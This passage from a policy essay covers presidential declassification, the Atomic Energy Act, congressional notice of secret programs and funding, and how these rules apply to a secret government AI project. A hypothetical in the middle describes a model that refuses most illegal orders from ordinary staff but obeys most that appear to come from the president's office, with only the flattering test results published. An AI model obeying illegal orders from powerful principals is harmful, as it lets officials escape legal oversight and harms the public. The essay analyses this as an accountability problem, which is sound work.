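The Nunes memo of 2018 is a messier case. Devin Nunes, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, had his staff write a four-page memo accusing the FBI of misleading a secret court when it applied to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. The FBI had relied partly on research that Democrats had paid for. It publicly objected that the memo omitted important facts, but Trump declassified the memo anyway, and the committee published it on 2 February. The committee also voted unanimously to release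 a reply by its Democrats, but on 9 February Trump refused to declassify it, citing the Justice Department's security concerns. A redacted version, released on 24 February, pointed out that the FBI had told the court that whoever commissioned the research was probably looking for material to discredit Trump's campaign.

The public therefore had the accusation for three weeks before it saw the Democrats' answer. That answer was also unreliable, because it defended the wiretap applications as sound, and in 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in them. In September 2018 Trump tried to release more of the surveillance documents, but he backed down within four days after the agencies objected. A president may have the legal power to declassify alone but find it hard to use when his own officials resist.

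In June 2026 Trump made Bill Pulte, who had no national security experience and was unlikely to resist him, acting director of national intelligence. On 1 July Trump told reporters that he had told Pulte, "You can declassify whatever you want." Asked whether this covered the 2020 election, which he falsely claims to have won, Trump said "it's fair", according to Reuters' *Trump urges acting spy chief to declassify records, including on 2020 election* (2026). The New Republic's *Trump Tells Loyalist Intel Chief to Go on Declassification Rampage* relayed an NBC report that a White House task force planned to release thousands of documents to support that claim. A former official quoted in DiMolfetta's *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants* (2026) warned that careless releases could get people killed. The Washington Post reported on 2 July that House Democrats had warned Pulte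 not to declassify election material selectively.

Pulte's release of 28 July included documents on Chinese plans to sway American opinion, redacted messages from someone who claimed to be "basically running a shadow government across the FBI", and intelligence papers on weaknesses in the 2020 election systems. Townhall's *DNI Director Bill Pulte Just Provided an Update on Layoffs and Election Security* (2026) is friendly to him, but the passages it quotes give little support to the claim that the election was stolen. Analysts wrote that several countries could get into election computers, but that "we do not know whether they have specific plans" to interfere. They also thought it would be difficult to change a whole state's results.

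So the documents partly corrected the story the White House wanted to tell with them. It is not known whether Pulte held back others that would have corrected it further. That same morning, he announced that he was cutting his staff by about 30 percent, which would leave fewer people in his office who could know whether he had.

### Why let a president do this?

The main defense of letting a president declassify alone and selectively is that an elected official must be able to overrule the agencies. Officials overclassify partly because they risk their careers only when they release too much. They also make mistakes they would like to hide. The wiretap of Carter Page is awkward for Trump's critics because the FBI opposed the memo's release, and its wiretap applications turned out to be full of errors. Presidents have also released secrets for political reasons without misleading anyone. Obama,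 for example, published the size of the nuclear stockpile in 2010 to help negotiations with Russia. In July 2026 a White House official defended the instruction to Pulte in similar terms and called Trump "the most transparent president in history".

The objection is that a president has his own mistakes to hide and controls the documents that would expose them. If he publishes part of a file, officials who know the rest commit a crime by disclosing it to correct him. Dudding goes further, arguing that a misleading release is worse than none because people cling to false beliefs that suit their politics even after a correction.

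That is too strong as a general rule, since the public learned something true from the eight pages on Iraq. But the defense only justifies a power to publish what agencies want to hide. It doesn't justify letting the same person decide whether anyone may publish a reply. Congress can also release classified information, but only information it has seen.

### A flattering test of a secret AI

In a hypothetical case, a government laboratory tests whether its new model will carry out illegal orders. The model refuses 198 of 200 orders that come from ordinary staff accounts, but only 60 of 200 that appear to come from the president's office. The president declassifies the first set of results, which is accurate, keeps the second secret, and announces that the country's most powerful AI obeys the law.

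He would also have a respectable reason to keep the second report secret, because it describes how to get around the model's safeguards. In AI evaluations generally, attackers can often learn what to try from the tests a model fails, while the tests it passes are usually safe to publish. An honest security review could therefore produce much the same one-sided record as a dishonest president would.

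Formally releasing the first report would show outsiders that the government stood behind the result. Researchers could check which version of the model the laboratory had tested, how many attempts it had made, and whether its tests included orders from senior officials. If the report did not mention such orders, they would know that it proved little about how the model responds to them. But they could not conclude that the laboratory had run the second test or that the model had failed it, and without access to the model they could not run that test themselves.

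Asking for the missing report would probably not help. The Obama administration's order requires a request for review to be specific enough for the agency to find the document, which is hard if nobody outside knows that it exists. Under the Freedom of Information Act, the laboratory could refuse to confirm or deny that it had any adverse results. Nobody could infer anything from the refusal, because it would be the same whether the laboratory had none or hundreds. Walker's opinion also follows earlier rulings that an agency that generally acknowledges a program does not have to reveal the parts it has not disclosed. Even if a president boasted vaguely about the project at a rally, the laboratory could still decline to admit that the project existed.

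Members of Congress who had read both reports would know that the public had been misled, but they could not freely explain why. The 2002 estimate put senators in the same position. A company that cooperated voluntarily, as in form C, would have more freedom, because it owns its test results and could publish the bad ones. But it might have promised the government not to publish them, or might stay silent to keep its customers.

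## Does the Atomic Energy Act show another way to keep a technology secret?

Congress itself wrote the secrecy rules for nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and the 1954 act of the same name that replaced it, made nearly all information about nuclear weapons secret by law, no matter who discovered it. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* (Quist, 2002), a history from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, these are the only US statutes to have set up a program for restricting information. A similar law for AI could set rules that no president could change by executive order. It could also extend secrecy to private research that the government now has no power to classify.

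### How nuclear research became secret

Nuclear secrecy began with scientists. After chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, the physicist Leo Szilard, then at Columbia University, tried to persuade colleagues in America, Britain and France to stop publishing on the subject. By June 1940 a committee of American scientists was reviewing papers before publication and holding back the sensitive ones. Researchers would still get credit, because journals would eventually print the withheld papers with their original dates.

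One withheld paper showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists measured graphite's properties incorrectly, gave up on it, and never obtained enough of the alternative, heavy water. Quist thinks the German program might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result. But a Soviet physicist noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on the atomic nucleus, and concluded that the work was now secret.

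The Manhattan Project, the Army program that built the atomic bomb, extended secrecy to companies and universities and told most workers only what their own tasks required. This secrecy may have been meant to prevent outside interference as well as foreign spying. Kenneth Nichols, deputy to the project's commander, General Leslie Groves, recalled telling the Air Force secretary in 1950 that such secrecy was "essential to avoid interference with any such command". This is an unusually frank admission that secrecy also benefits the people in charge, though Groves was not running a rogue program, since President Roosevelt had given him written instructions.

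In December 1945 Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill that would have left basic nuclear science open and restricted only technical information. Nobody could find a workable line between the two, and news in early 1946 of Soviet spying strengthened the case for tight control. The final act restricted nearly all atomic energy information and transferred the program from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission.

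### What the law covers

The 1954 Act defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" three subjects: the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes data the government has declassified or moved to another category. The 1946 definition was much the same but did not mention weapons design.

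Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to decide to classify it. A new bomb design is secret from the moment someone works it out. For the power-grid report, by contrast, an official with the right authority had to identify the damage that disclosure could do. Officials may still have to judge whether a document fits the definition, but they don't have to show that the particular document is dangerous.

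The Act also covers information that the government doesn't own, produce or control. A private physicist may lawfully work out a bomb design at home, but she may not give it to anyone who lacks authorization. Without a clearance, she might not even be allowed to keep her own notes.

The government has seldom used this power against private people, and has mostly asked for their cooperation. In 1950 the Commission objected to parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, and *Scientific American* cut several sentences and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s four companies stopped their private research on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, after the Commission asked them to. For private research, "born secret" has come to involve an official decision. Under rules from 1998, only the energy secretary or the deputy secretary can declare privately generated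 information to be Restricted Data, and must do so personally and in writing. A secretary first did this in June 2001, for a method of enriching uranium with lasers.

Under the Atomic Energy Act, anyone who discloses Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. Someone who only has reason to believe that the disclosure will have that effect faces up to ten years. The executive order on classification carries only administrative penalties, so prosecutors who want to jail someone for leaking ordinary secrets need a statute, usually the Espionage Act. They tend to use that law for nuclear secrets too. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) gives the example of Ben-Ami Kadish, arrested in 2008 for passing about 150 documents to an Israeli agent. Some contained Restricted Data, but prosecutors charged him with espionage instead of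 using the Atomic Energy Act. A more distinctive provision of the Act lets the government ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens.

### Who can release it

Section 142 of the Act gave the Atomic Energy Commission the power to release Restricted Data. The Energy Department now holds that power. It must continuously review the data and declassify whatever it can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security".

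Some of the information describes how the armed forces would use nuclear weapons, and officers need to read it without the special clearances for atomic secrets. The Energy and Defense departments can therefore move it into a category called Formerly Restricted Data if they agree that it relates mainly to military use and that the rules for ordinary defense secrets will protect it. Despite the name, it is still classified. The two departments can also agree to move weapons design information back to Restricted Data. The Energy Department and the director of national intelligence can similarly agree to remove information about other countries' nuclear programs from the Restricted Data category.

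Publishing information about military use also takes the agreement of both departments. If they disagree, the president decides. Section 142 gives him no other role, whereas under the executive order he can probably declassify anything by himself. Congress has kept the two systems apart in other laws. Under *50 USC 2671*, the energy secretary must have the department's secret documents checked for Restricted Data before releasing them, and may not let documents be declassified automatically if that could accidentally release Restricted Data.

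Requiring the energy secretary's approval to release information restricts a president less than it seems to, because he can fire a secretary who refuses. But he still needs a second official to sign, and a firing would attract attention. If he published a bomb design over the secretary's objection, he would be violating a statute, and Justice Jackson thought presidential power was weakest when a president acts against the will of Congress. The Act does much less to stop a president from keeping too much secret. He cannot expand the definition of Restricted Data by order, but he can still classify other information under his own rules.

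### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in the 1946 Act to watch what the executive did behind this secrecy. The committee had nine senators and nine representatives. The Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed", a phrase that Congress later reused for its intelligence committees. The 1954 Act gave the Defense Department the same duty for its nuclear work. The committee could subpoena witnesses. Both chambers sent it their atomic energy bills, and it could send legislation to the floor of each chamber, which joint committees normally cannot do.

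So the committee's members knew about the program and could change it, but they mostly wanted it to grow. In late 1949 a majority of the commissioners opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, but McMahon, by then the committee's chairman, pressed President Truman to approve it. In the 1950s the committee joined industry in pushing for the release of reactor information that companies needed to build power stations. Quist notes that the committee knew this would help other countries towards nuclear weapons.

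Critics came to see the committee and the Commission as partners. In 1974 Congress split up the Commission, partly to separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion. In 1977 Congress abolished the committee and divided its work among several other committees.

A committee with the same powers would make an AI project much harder to capture, because eighteen legislators from both parties would know about it and could cut it back. But many of them would probably be enthusiastic about the technology and might be slow to ask whether the project had gone too far.

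### The hydrogen bomb article

The main court test of "born secret" began on 27 February 1979, when the managing editor of *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, sent an article to the Energy Department and asked it to verify the technical details. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written the article, titled "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It." He and his editors wanted to show that government secrecy was futile and that citizens needed the facts to debate nuclear weapons.

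Officials there concluded that much of the article was Restricted Data. They offered to help rewrite those passages, but the magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March. A federal judge, Robert Warren, temporarily blocked publication the next day. On 26 March he proposed that a panel including weapons scientists and journalists mediate the dispute. He warned that he would otherwise issue a longer-lasting injunction, and he did so the same day.

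The magazine argued that everything in the article was already public. Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, found that some of it had appeared in scattered sources, but that nobody had published a correct description of the type of design used in American hydrogen bombs. He thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends, though it was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people.

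Court orders that forbid publication in advance are called prior restraints, and American courts presume that they violate the First Amendment. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren considered that case different because the papers were historical, the government had not shown how they affected national security, and no specific statute was involved. He also reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously damage free speech, but wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all."

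That comparison would justify suppressing almost anything that might contribute to a catastrophe, however small the chance. The Federation of American Scientists had warned the judge that similar cases could arise over other technologies, such as genetic engineering. Warren also concluded that the danger would have justified an injunction even without the Atomic Energy Act. A president who wanted to stop the publication of AI research could cite that conclusion without waiting for Congress, though it carries little weight as precedent.

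The government dropped the case before a higher court could rule on it, after another newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter containing essentially the same information. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), without an opinion. Morland's article became the magazine's cover story that November, according to The Progressive.

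No appeals court has decided whether Congress can make a private person's discoveries secret from the moment they occur. Even Warren's ruling was preliminary, and it concerned an article that its author was about to publish. It did not settle whether the government could punish a scientist for discussing her own unpublished work with a colleague, or stop a company from continuing its research.

### What would an AI secrecy act cover?

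Mark and Scher present the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research. They consider classification a sound policy but acknowledge legal difficulties. The first is that the executive cannot do it alone. Courts now expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance, and Mark and Scher found no law that authorizes the government to classify private AI research. They don't think the Defense Production Act provides that authority, because it lets the government secure scarce supplies for national defense, and model weights are not scarce when anyone who has them can copy them.

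Congress would have to define the secret, which would be harder than it was in 1954. Model weights are the easiest part to define because they are files, but the law would still have to specify which models it covered. It could cover every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, but training methods keep improving, so a later model could be just as dangerous while staying under the limit. It could instead cover models with certain dangerous abilities, but a company might then have a secret model on its servers for weeks before learning from its tests that the law covered it.

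The same AI training method might improve both a hospital's software and a cyberweapon, which is the kind of problem that defeated McMahon's first draft. Nuclear regulators found a partial answer for newer ways of enriching uranium. Research on them can stay open until it shows a "reasonable potential" to produce practical quantities of bomb material, and then it becomes secret. An AI law could similarly leave a training method open until tests showed that it could produce a sufficiently dangerous model. But by then researchers might have been discussing it in public for months.

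Evaluations are the most important category for executive capture. Under a broad law, the power-grid report would be secret even if a company had written it about its own model. A test showing that a model obeyed illegal orders from the president's office would also be secret, and even a company in form C could no longer publish the result. The definition of Restricted Data also includes the "utilization" of weapons. If Congress copied that word into an AI law, the law could keep secret how officials were using a model, which is what overseers would most need to know. A safer law would cover only the technical details that let someone repeat an attack, not findings about whom a model obeys.

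### The First Amendment

The courts would probably treat weights and training methods differently. Mark and Scher rely on the case of Daniel Bernstein, who in the 1990s challenged export rules that kept him from freely publishing an encryption program. Judges accepted that his source code was speech, because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The federal appeals court did not extend this protection to object code, the version that only a machine reads. Weights resemble object code, since people don't discuss a model parameter by parameter. Training algorithms are more like source code, since they are readable text and universities teach them.

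The Bernstein ruling doesn't bind any court today, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. But if Mark and Scher are right, Congress could restrict the release of dangerous weights fairly easily and would struggle to stop a professor from publishing a training method. To block publication in advance, the government would have to show that it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 the government could point to decades of hydrogen bomb tests. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. The classified testing of models' hacking abilities under the June 2026 order might supply stronger evidence, but the judge would have to rely on secret results from the government while it was trying to block publication.

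A licensing law might be easier to defend. It would require a company to get approval before releasing a powerful model, as an aircraft maker must before selling a new design. Courts accept licenses that affect speech if the standards are clear, decisions are prompt, judges can review them, and the government has to justify a refusal. Licensing could keep dangerous weights off the internet without making the underlying research secret, but it would do less to stop researchers from spreading a dangerous method.

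### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

Supporters of the comparison include Chris Wright, the energy secretary, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. The best argument for it is that nuclear weapons have spread slowly. Mark and Scher note that nobody has used one in war since 1945, only nine states have them, and there are no widely publicized reports of a terrorist group acquiring one.

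They admit that secrecy may have contributed indirectly, and the scarcity of enriched uranium and plutonium probably mattered more. A country that stole a bomb design still had to make the material, whereas a thief who stole a model's weights would need only computers to run it. Secrecy would therefore be more useful for AI than it was for the bomb, but also harder to maintain, because AI research would be at least as easy to share as the classified assessments of the war in Ukraine that circulated in Discord chat rooms in 2023. Jack Teixeira, who posted them, was later convicted.

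Another difference is that in 1946 "born secret" mostly covered work that was already secret. The government owned nearly all the fissionable material in the country, and most nuclear discoveries came from its facilities. Private companies now train frontier AI models and sell access to them, so a similar law for AI would have to impose secrecy on an existing industry.

Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. She cites two experts who point out that nuclear technology has no equivalent to the public release of a powerful, general-purpose tool that its users can improve. But she finds the comparison useful as a warning against giving one person enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that may eventually harm millions. The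 Atomic Energy Act controls who may learn how a bomb works, but for decades it has left the president with sole authority to use one.

### The price of a statute

An AI secrecy act would let Congress add protections that an executive order lacks. Congress could guarantee a committee full access to the project, or require two departments to approve any release of information, so that it would be harder to mislead people by releasing only part of the evidence. A president could not repeal these protections alone, though the president's officials would still decide which research met the act's definition.

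In exchange, the executive would gain power over people it does not now control. Access to Restricted Data requires a security clearance. If Congress applied the same rule to frontier AI, engineers at private laboratories would need the government's permission to do their jobs, and officials could withdraw it. The *Lee* decision on clearances would then affect people who had never worked for the government. An engineer who criticized how the president was using a model could lose the right to discuss her own research. Congress could prevent this by giving her a right to challenge the decision in court, and a law without that right would make capture easier.

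## Who in Congress must be told about a secret program?

Several statutes already require the executive branch to tell some members of Congress about secret programs, usually before they start, so Congress does not need a new law to hear about a secret AI project. But the number of members told varies widely depending on whether officials treat the program as intelligence, covert action, a weapon or something else, and officials mostly choose that label themselves.

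### Intelligence activities

Under section 501 of the National Security Act, the president must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant planned ones. He must also promptly report illegal intelligence activities and any steps to correct them. This is a weak safeguard if the president ordered the illegal activity, since he would have to report himself. He doesn't need the committees' approval for the activities he reports.

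Agency heads have a similar duty under section 502 to report significant plans and failures in writing, with the facts and an explanation of why they matter. But this duty applies only as far as it is consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources, methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters". An agency head could cite that phrase to delay a report or leave things out. The committees could answer that, under section 501, nothing in the Act lets an agency withhold information on the ground that telling the committees would be an unauthorized disclosure. The two sides would have to bargain to settle the dispute.

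In 2022 Congress wrote a tighter rule for "controlled access programs", the intelligence agencies' specially restricted compartments. Under section 501A, an agency must notify the intelligence committees, both appropriations committees and the four party leaders before it creates one. The director of national intelligence must then brief them at least twice a year. In December 2024 Congress barred agencies from spending intelligence money on a new controlled access program until they have given notice. It also made it harder for agencies to drop an overseer by relabeling a program. They must now give notice before moving a capability out of a controlled access program, for instance into a Pentagon special access program, unless a reorganization or an urgent counterintelligence problem requires the move.

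### Covert action

Covert action is activity meant to influence events abroad while hiding the government's role. Before authorizing it, the president must sign a finding, a written determination that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, he can decide first and put the finding in writing within 48 hours. Under section 503, a finding cannot approve something that has already happened or authorize a violation of the Constitution or a statute. It must name the agencies that will participate significantly and state whether outsiders, such as companies, will do so too.

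Normally the president must report the finding in writing to both intelligence committees before the action begins. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", he can report it only to the Gang of Eight, the two parties' leaders in each chamber and on each intelligence committee. He must give them his reasons in writing and give the other committee members a general description of the finding. After 180 days he must either let the full committees see the finding or explain again why he won't. He can renew the restriction as often as he likes.

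The president can also tell nobody in Congress beforehand, as long as he informs the committees "in a timely fashion" and explains the delay. Congress left "timely" undefined when it wrote this law in 1991, even though the Reagan administration had hidden arms sales to Iran from both committees. Informal promises had not worked either. The Congressional Research Service (2006) describes a 1986 agreement in which the CIA director promised to notify the Senate committee before an operation supplied significant military equipment for the first time. When the agreement was made, the committee did not know that President Reagan had reportedly signed a finding several months earlier authorizing secret missile transfers to Iran.

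By law, no agency may spend money on a covert action until the president has signed a finding. If he signed one but did not report it to Congress, he would break the reporting rule, but the spending ban would not stop him from paying for the operation.

The procedure for reporting covert action to Congress would not cover a president's use of an AI system against his opponents at home. Covert action, by definition, concerns conditions abroad, and the law forbids any covert action intended to influence American politics, so there would be no lawful finding to report.

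### Pentagon and Energy Department programs

The Pentagon cannot start a special access program until it has notified the defense committees and waited 30 days. Section 119 of Title 10 defines these as the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers and the appropriations subcommittees on defense. The Pentagon also had to send the committees yearly reports on each program's costs and progress, but that requirement ended in December 2021, according to a note in the Code.

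The defense secretary can waive parts of the reporting rules, case by case, if including certain information in a report would harm national security. He must then give that information, and his reasons for the waiver, to the chair and senior minority member of each committee and subcommittee. This is at most twelve people, and fewer if someone leads both a committee and its subcommittee. A program with such a waiver is called a waived program. The waiver covers the reports but not the notice required before a program starts, so on a strict reading the full committees should still learn that a waived program exists. However, the section does not specify what the notice must contain, and a code name might be enough.

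Congress also requires reports on the access lists that the Pentagon uses to restrict some information without creating a special access program. According to the legal summary site PolicyRisk, the same law bars the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence from ending the defense committees' access to classified programs that the committees could already see when the 2022 defense act became law.

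Within the Energy Department, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, reports under its own section of the law. The rest of the department follows a 1993 law on special access programs in other agencies, which also requires 30 days' notice. Under that law, the department must tell the party leaders, the committees that authorize and fund its work, the Senate homeland security committee and the House oversight committee. The energy secretary can waive reporting requirements but gains very little by doing so, because the withheld information still goes to the same committees.

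Finally, in 2022 Congress passed a catch-all law for sensitive programs that other laws miss. It covers any program similar to a special access program, anywhere in the government, "including one established at the direction of the President". An agency must notify the four party leaders 30 days before starting such a program and cannot spend money on it until it has briefed them. Of these laws, this one may be the most useful against executive capture, because it applies to the White House.

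None of these sections sets a penalty for an official who ignores it.

### One project under six labels

Suppose the government wants a version of a frontier model that can find and exploit flaws in power grids. The figures below are based on the statutes and approximate committee sizes in 2026.

| How officials set up the project | Members told in the ordinary case | Fewest the law allows |
|---|---|---|
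| Intelligence agency's controlled access program | More than 100 | The same |
| Covert action against a foreign grid | About 40 | 8, or nobody until later |
| Pentagon special access program | More than 150 | 12 or fewer, if waived |
| Energy Department special access program, outside nuclear weapons | About 200 | The same |
| White House program using a company's model | 4 | 4 |
| Pentagon office's informal cooperation with a company | Possibly nobody | Nobody |

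The labels also overlap. Training the model might be one program and using it abroad another, and different members of Congress might be told about each. If the armed forces attacked the grid, the government might call it a "traditional" military activity, which the covert action law excludes.

Form C, a company's voluntary cooperation, fits these laws badly. If a White House office gave a few approved people access to a special version of the model, the catch-all would probably apply. The president's lawyers could argue that the program belonged to the company and the White House was only a customer. That argument would be weaker if officials chose the model's tasks and controlled the list of users.

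The Pentagon could more easily avoid telling Congress. The catch-all excludes it, the intelligence agencies, and any department that runs special access programs, because other laws cover them. But those laws mostly cover programs that a department has formally restricted. If a Pentagon office used the company's model under an ordinary confidentiality agreement, it might have no duty to tell Congress. An intelligence agency would find it harder to avoid disclosure, since section 502 also covers activities that others carry out on its behalf.

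In 1990, Congress passed a bill that would have treated asking a private citizen to conduct a covert action as a covert action in itself, so the request would have required a finding. President George H. W. Bush refused to sign it, mainly because he considered that provision too vague, according to a later Senate Intelligence Committee report. Under the law that replaced it, a finding must disclose a company's significant part in an operation, but officials could argue that merely asking the company for help requires no finding.

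### Why being told may not be enough

In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a briefing on a secret program to monitor Americans' communications without warrants. He could not consult his staff or a lawyer about it. That day he wrote to Vice President Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the program. He wrote the letter by hand, because he could not give it to a typist, and kept a copy in a sealed envelope. The program continued, and the public learned of it from the *New York Times* more than two years later.

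At Gang of Eight briefings, members have generally not been allowed to bring staff or take away notes. A member who objects cannot veto the program. She can complain to the president, but she cannot explain her objection to most of her colleagues or to voters.

An AI project would be even harder to judge from a briefing. Officials could truthfully report that the model had refused nearly all illegal orders from ordinary staff. A member would need to know enough about testing to ask whether anyone had tried the same orders from the president's office. She would also need someone to check the answer, because very few members have trained a model or designed a test for one. An administration could therefore inform all eight leaders on time and in writing without giving them any real idea of what the system would do.

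### Recent disputes over notice

How much notice Congress gets has also depended on how much the president trusts the people he is supposed to tell. The clearest recent examples are military operations. The covert action law probably did not apply to them because the government acknowledged them, but by custom presidents often brief the Gang of Eight before such operations.

Before the United States struck three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the Republican chairs of both intelligence committees had been in touch with the White House, but their Democratic counterparts had not been briefed, according to a CNN report relayed by Mack (2025) in *Dem Intel Leaders Not Briefed Before Strike, but GOP Was*. ABC News' *Republicans largely back Trump on Venezuela action, Democrats decry it as unjustified* reported that no member of the Gang of Eight was briefed before the January 2026 raid that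 captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump had indicated weeks earlier that he would not brief lawmakers in advance because they might leak. Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate committee, defended the decision not to tell them by saying the raid was an arrest.

The administration behaved differently the next month, before it attacked Iran again in February 2026. According to Mint's *What is the Gang of Eight?*, Secretary of State Marco Rubio briefed the Gang of Eight that week, then called all eight members before the attack and reached seven.

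NDTV's *US Intelligence Sharing On Iran, Other Threats Slowed Under Trump*, a Reuters report from November 2026, cites two people who said lawmakers and their staff briefly stopped receiving reports from the director of national intelligence after both the 2025 strikes and the Maduro raid. The director's team had accused lawmakers of leaking. The reports may have been assessments of foreign events rather than notices of what American agencies were doing, so it isn't clear that the interruption broke section 501. It does show that the executive can stop sending reports and that Congress has no quick way to make it resume.

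The risk of leaks is a reasonable argument for not telling Congress about a raid that is hours away, when soldiers could die, but a much weaker one for withholding an AI project that may run for years.

### What Congress can do about it

Congress can penalize a president who withholds information. The Senate can refuse to confirm his nominees until he answers its questions, and a single senator can slow a nomination. A president can get around this for a time by using acting officials, as Trump did when he put Bill Pulte in charge of national intelligence. Congress can also refuse to fund a project, or forbid an agency to spend money on it until a committee has seen its test results. These funding limits work best when members know which project to name, and the black budget hides many projects.

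Committees can subpoena documents and witnesses, though the majority party usually decides whether to do so. The House can hold an official in contempt, but the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute. Enforcement is also slow. A House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he didn't testify until June 2021, after Trump had left office.

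Congress may find it easier to get information from a company than from the White House. In form C, most of the company's own records are unclassified, so it could not withhold those as classified. It would also have to consider how shareholders and customers would react if it defied Congress. But a committee must suspect the arrangement exists before it can ask about it.

The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause gives some protection to a member of Congress who thinks the public should know a secret. It bars anyone outside Congress from questioning members over what they say during legislative work. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting and put the rest in its record. The Supreme Court held the next year that prosecutors could not pursue him for either act, but that the clause did not cover his arrangement with a private publisher. The Senate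 could still have punished him. If a member did the same today, the executive might also stop briefing her committee.

The Senate has a more orderly procedure under Senate Resolution 400, which created its intelligence committee in 1976. The committee can vote to release classified information if that would serve the public interest. The president then has five days to object personally and in writing, certifying that the harm outweighs any public interest. If he does, the committee can refer the question to the full Senate, which debates it in closed session and then holds a public vote that the president cannot veto.

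The Senate has apparently never used this procedure to overrule a president. The House has a similar one, and its intelligence committee used it to release the Nunes memo in 2018, with Trump's agreement. When Trump then objected to the Democrats' reply, the committee could have asked the full House to publish it anyway. The Republican majority did not, and the Democrats had to negotiate over redactions.

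### The new majorities

That kind of choice will belong to Democrats from 3 January 2027, when they take control of both chambers. They won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44 on 3 November 2026, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The 56 include two independents, as Outlook India's *A Third Impeachment?* notes.

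The Gang of Eight always has four members from each party, so the election will not change its balance. But Democrats will now chair both intelligence committees, and section 503 requires the president to give each chair a signed copy of every finding he reports. If he told only his own party's leaders, as he reportedly did in June 2025, he would now leave out the people who control subpoenas and the Senate's calendar.

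An inquiry into how chips made by Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, reached China already shows the difference. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) quotes Jim Himes, the House Intelligence Committee's senior Democrat, complaining that its Republican chair had kept the committee out of interviews with the company's chief executive. Himes could only promise to pursue the matter next year. Four other senior Democrats asked Trump for the White House's communications with Nvidia's board, which had reinstated the chief executive after Trump lobbied it. They could only request such records in December, but a committee could subpoena them from January. Similar records could reveal an unpublished AI arrangement.

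Democratic leaders have promised many subpoenas. Robert Garcia, who is expected to chair the House oversight committee, responded to the results with "LAWYER UP", according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Lawyer up’* (2026). He has also sent 12 notices telling recipients to preserve documents on subjects including the Trump family's business interests and alleged misconduct at the Department of Homeland Security. Lau and colleagues describe an oversight agenda that includes AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. Wiblin, in *The Congress that could decide AI*, wants committees to ask the companies under oath which models they are training and whether they have hidden embarrassing safety tests. Committees could also usefully ask whether any government office has a version of a model that the company doesn't offer to anyone else.

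New laws will be much harder to pass because Trump has promised to become "Mr. Veto", according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). If everyone votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A stricter rule on notifying Congress would have a better chance as part of the annual defense bill or a spending bill, which a president is reluctant to veto. Subpoenas, hearings and a Senate vote to release a secret don't need the president's signature.

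Congress has not decided who would oversee a frontier AI project. Senator Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee on AI, similar to the old Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, but on 1 December he lost the contest for Senate Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position on the idea. In the House, Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker, had not ruled out a special panel as of October, but some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against it to keep their jurisdictions. If they succeed, how the executive labels a secret AI project will still determine which committee hears about it.

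## Can a secret AI project be paid for without Congress knowing?

The Constitution's Appropriations Clause gives Congress the power of the purse by letting the government draw money from the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law". The same sentence requires the government to publish "a regular Statement and Account" of its income and spending "from time to time". Congress enforces the first rule fairly well but has mostly let presidents avoid the second. Neither rule is much of a check on a secret AI project if a private company has already bought the computers.

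### The rules on spending

An agency may spend appropriated money only on the purposes Congress provided it for. Under the Antideficiency Act, officials may not spend or promise more than Congress has appropriated, and they generally may not accept unpaid work. An official who knowingly breaks the Act can go to prison for up to two years, and the agency must report the violation to Congress. But only the Justice Department can prosecute, and apparently no one has ever been convicted under the Act.

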